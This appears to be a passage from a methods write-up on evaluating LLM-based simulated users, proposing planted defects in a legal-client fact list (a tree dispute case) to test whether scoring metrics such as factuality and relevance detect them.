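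Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the profiles and labelled the reactions of both simulated and real users, so its biases could affect both sides of the comparison. In related work, *MirrorBench* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), changing only the model that judged how human a simulated user seemed moved one score between about 0.45 and 0.81.

The reference for ranking assistants has a similar limit, because it records how satisfied real users appeared to be. *GAUGE* (2026) found that approval was unrelated to task success in customer service, so a judge that matched people's satisfaction ratings could still rank assistants wrongly. A simulator that reproduced the reference ranking perfectly might make the same mistake.

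The biggest gap for fact-list users is the subject matter. People making software and documents see the work develop and may form their requirements as they go, whereas a patient or legal client mostly has facts that existed before the conversation. None of the ten kinds of damage makes a simulator invent a symptom, agree to a leading question or answer something it should refuse, so the results do not show whether any suite would detect these faults.

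### An illustration with the tree dispute

The same method could test the scores for a fact-list simulator. The table below is an illustration, not a published experiment. It uses the homeowner's finer list, in which k_2c is the arborist's report and k_5 is the plumber's quote.

| Damage | Question and resulting reply | Score that ought to fall | Score that could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete k_2c from the client's list | "Has an expert looked at this?" "I don't know." | Relevance, and any criterion for withheld facts | Factuality, if it ignores refusals |
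| Add a false fact, that a branch dented the homeowner's car | "Is there any other damage?" "A branch dented my car." | Factuality | Relevance, if all its questions come from true facts |
| Change the quote in k_5 from $6,400 to $4,600 | "What will the repairs cost?" "$4,600." | Factuality | Factuality by sentence similarity |
| Switch off the rule against broad requests | "Tell me everything." The client recites its list. | Premature disclosure | Factuality |
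| Switch off the rule against legal conclusions | "Is this a section 9 case?" "Yes." | Factuality | Premature disclosure, since the conclusion is not a listed fact |
| Reword k_5 without changing its meaning | "What will the repairs cost?" "The plumber wants $6,400." | None | Not applicable |

The evaluator must damage only the client's copy of the fact list and score the replies against the original. If the scorer also received the false fact about the car, factuality would stay at 100%. Zhang and colleagues deleted facts in *LexPilot* to check that the client would admit not knowing, whereas here the score should detect the missing answer as a fault.

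For some kinds of damage, the evaluator can predict how far the score should fall. The finer list has eight hidden facts, and MediQ's relevance test turns each one into a question. If the client answers all eight correctly before the deletion, losing k_2c should lower relevance from 100% to 87.5% under the formula that counts matching statements. A much smaller fall would suggest that the score gives credit for a refusal where the client should have answered.

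A planted defect must also show up in the conversation. A client without the rule against broad requests behaves normally until someone makes one, so the evaluator should put the same prepared questions to both versions of the client. *Mubric* (2026), a method for improving the checklists that language models use when judging, has a useful safeguard in which a separate model confirms that each planted defect is present and lowers quality before the defect counts in the test.

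The harmless rewording in the last row checks for false alarms. If factuality falls as much for a reworded quote as for a wrong one, the change in wording is lowering the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) uses this kind of control for judges of computer programs, comparing each planted bug with an edit that doesn't change how the program runs. The evaluator should also run the undamaged client twice on the same questions, because the difference between those runs shows how much the score can fall by chance.
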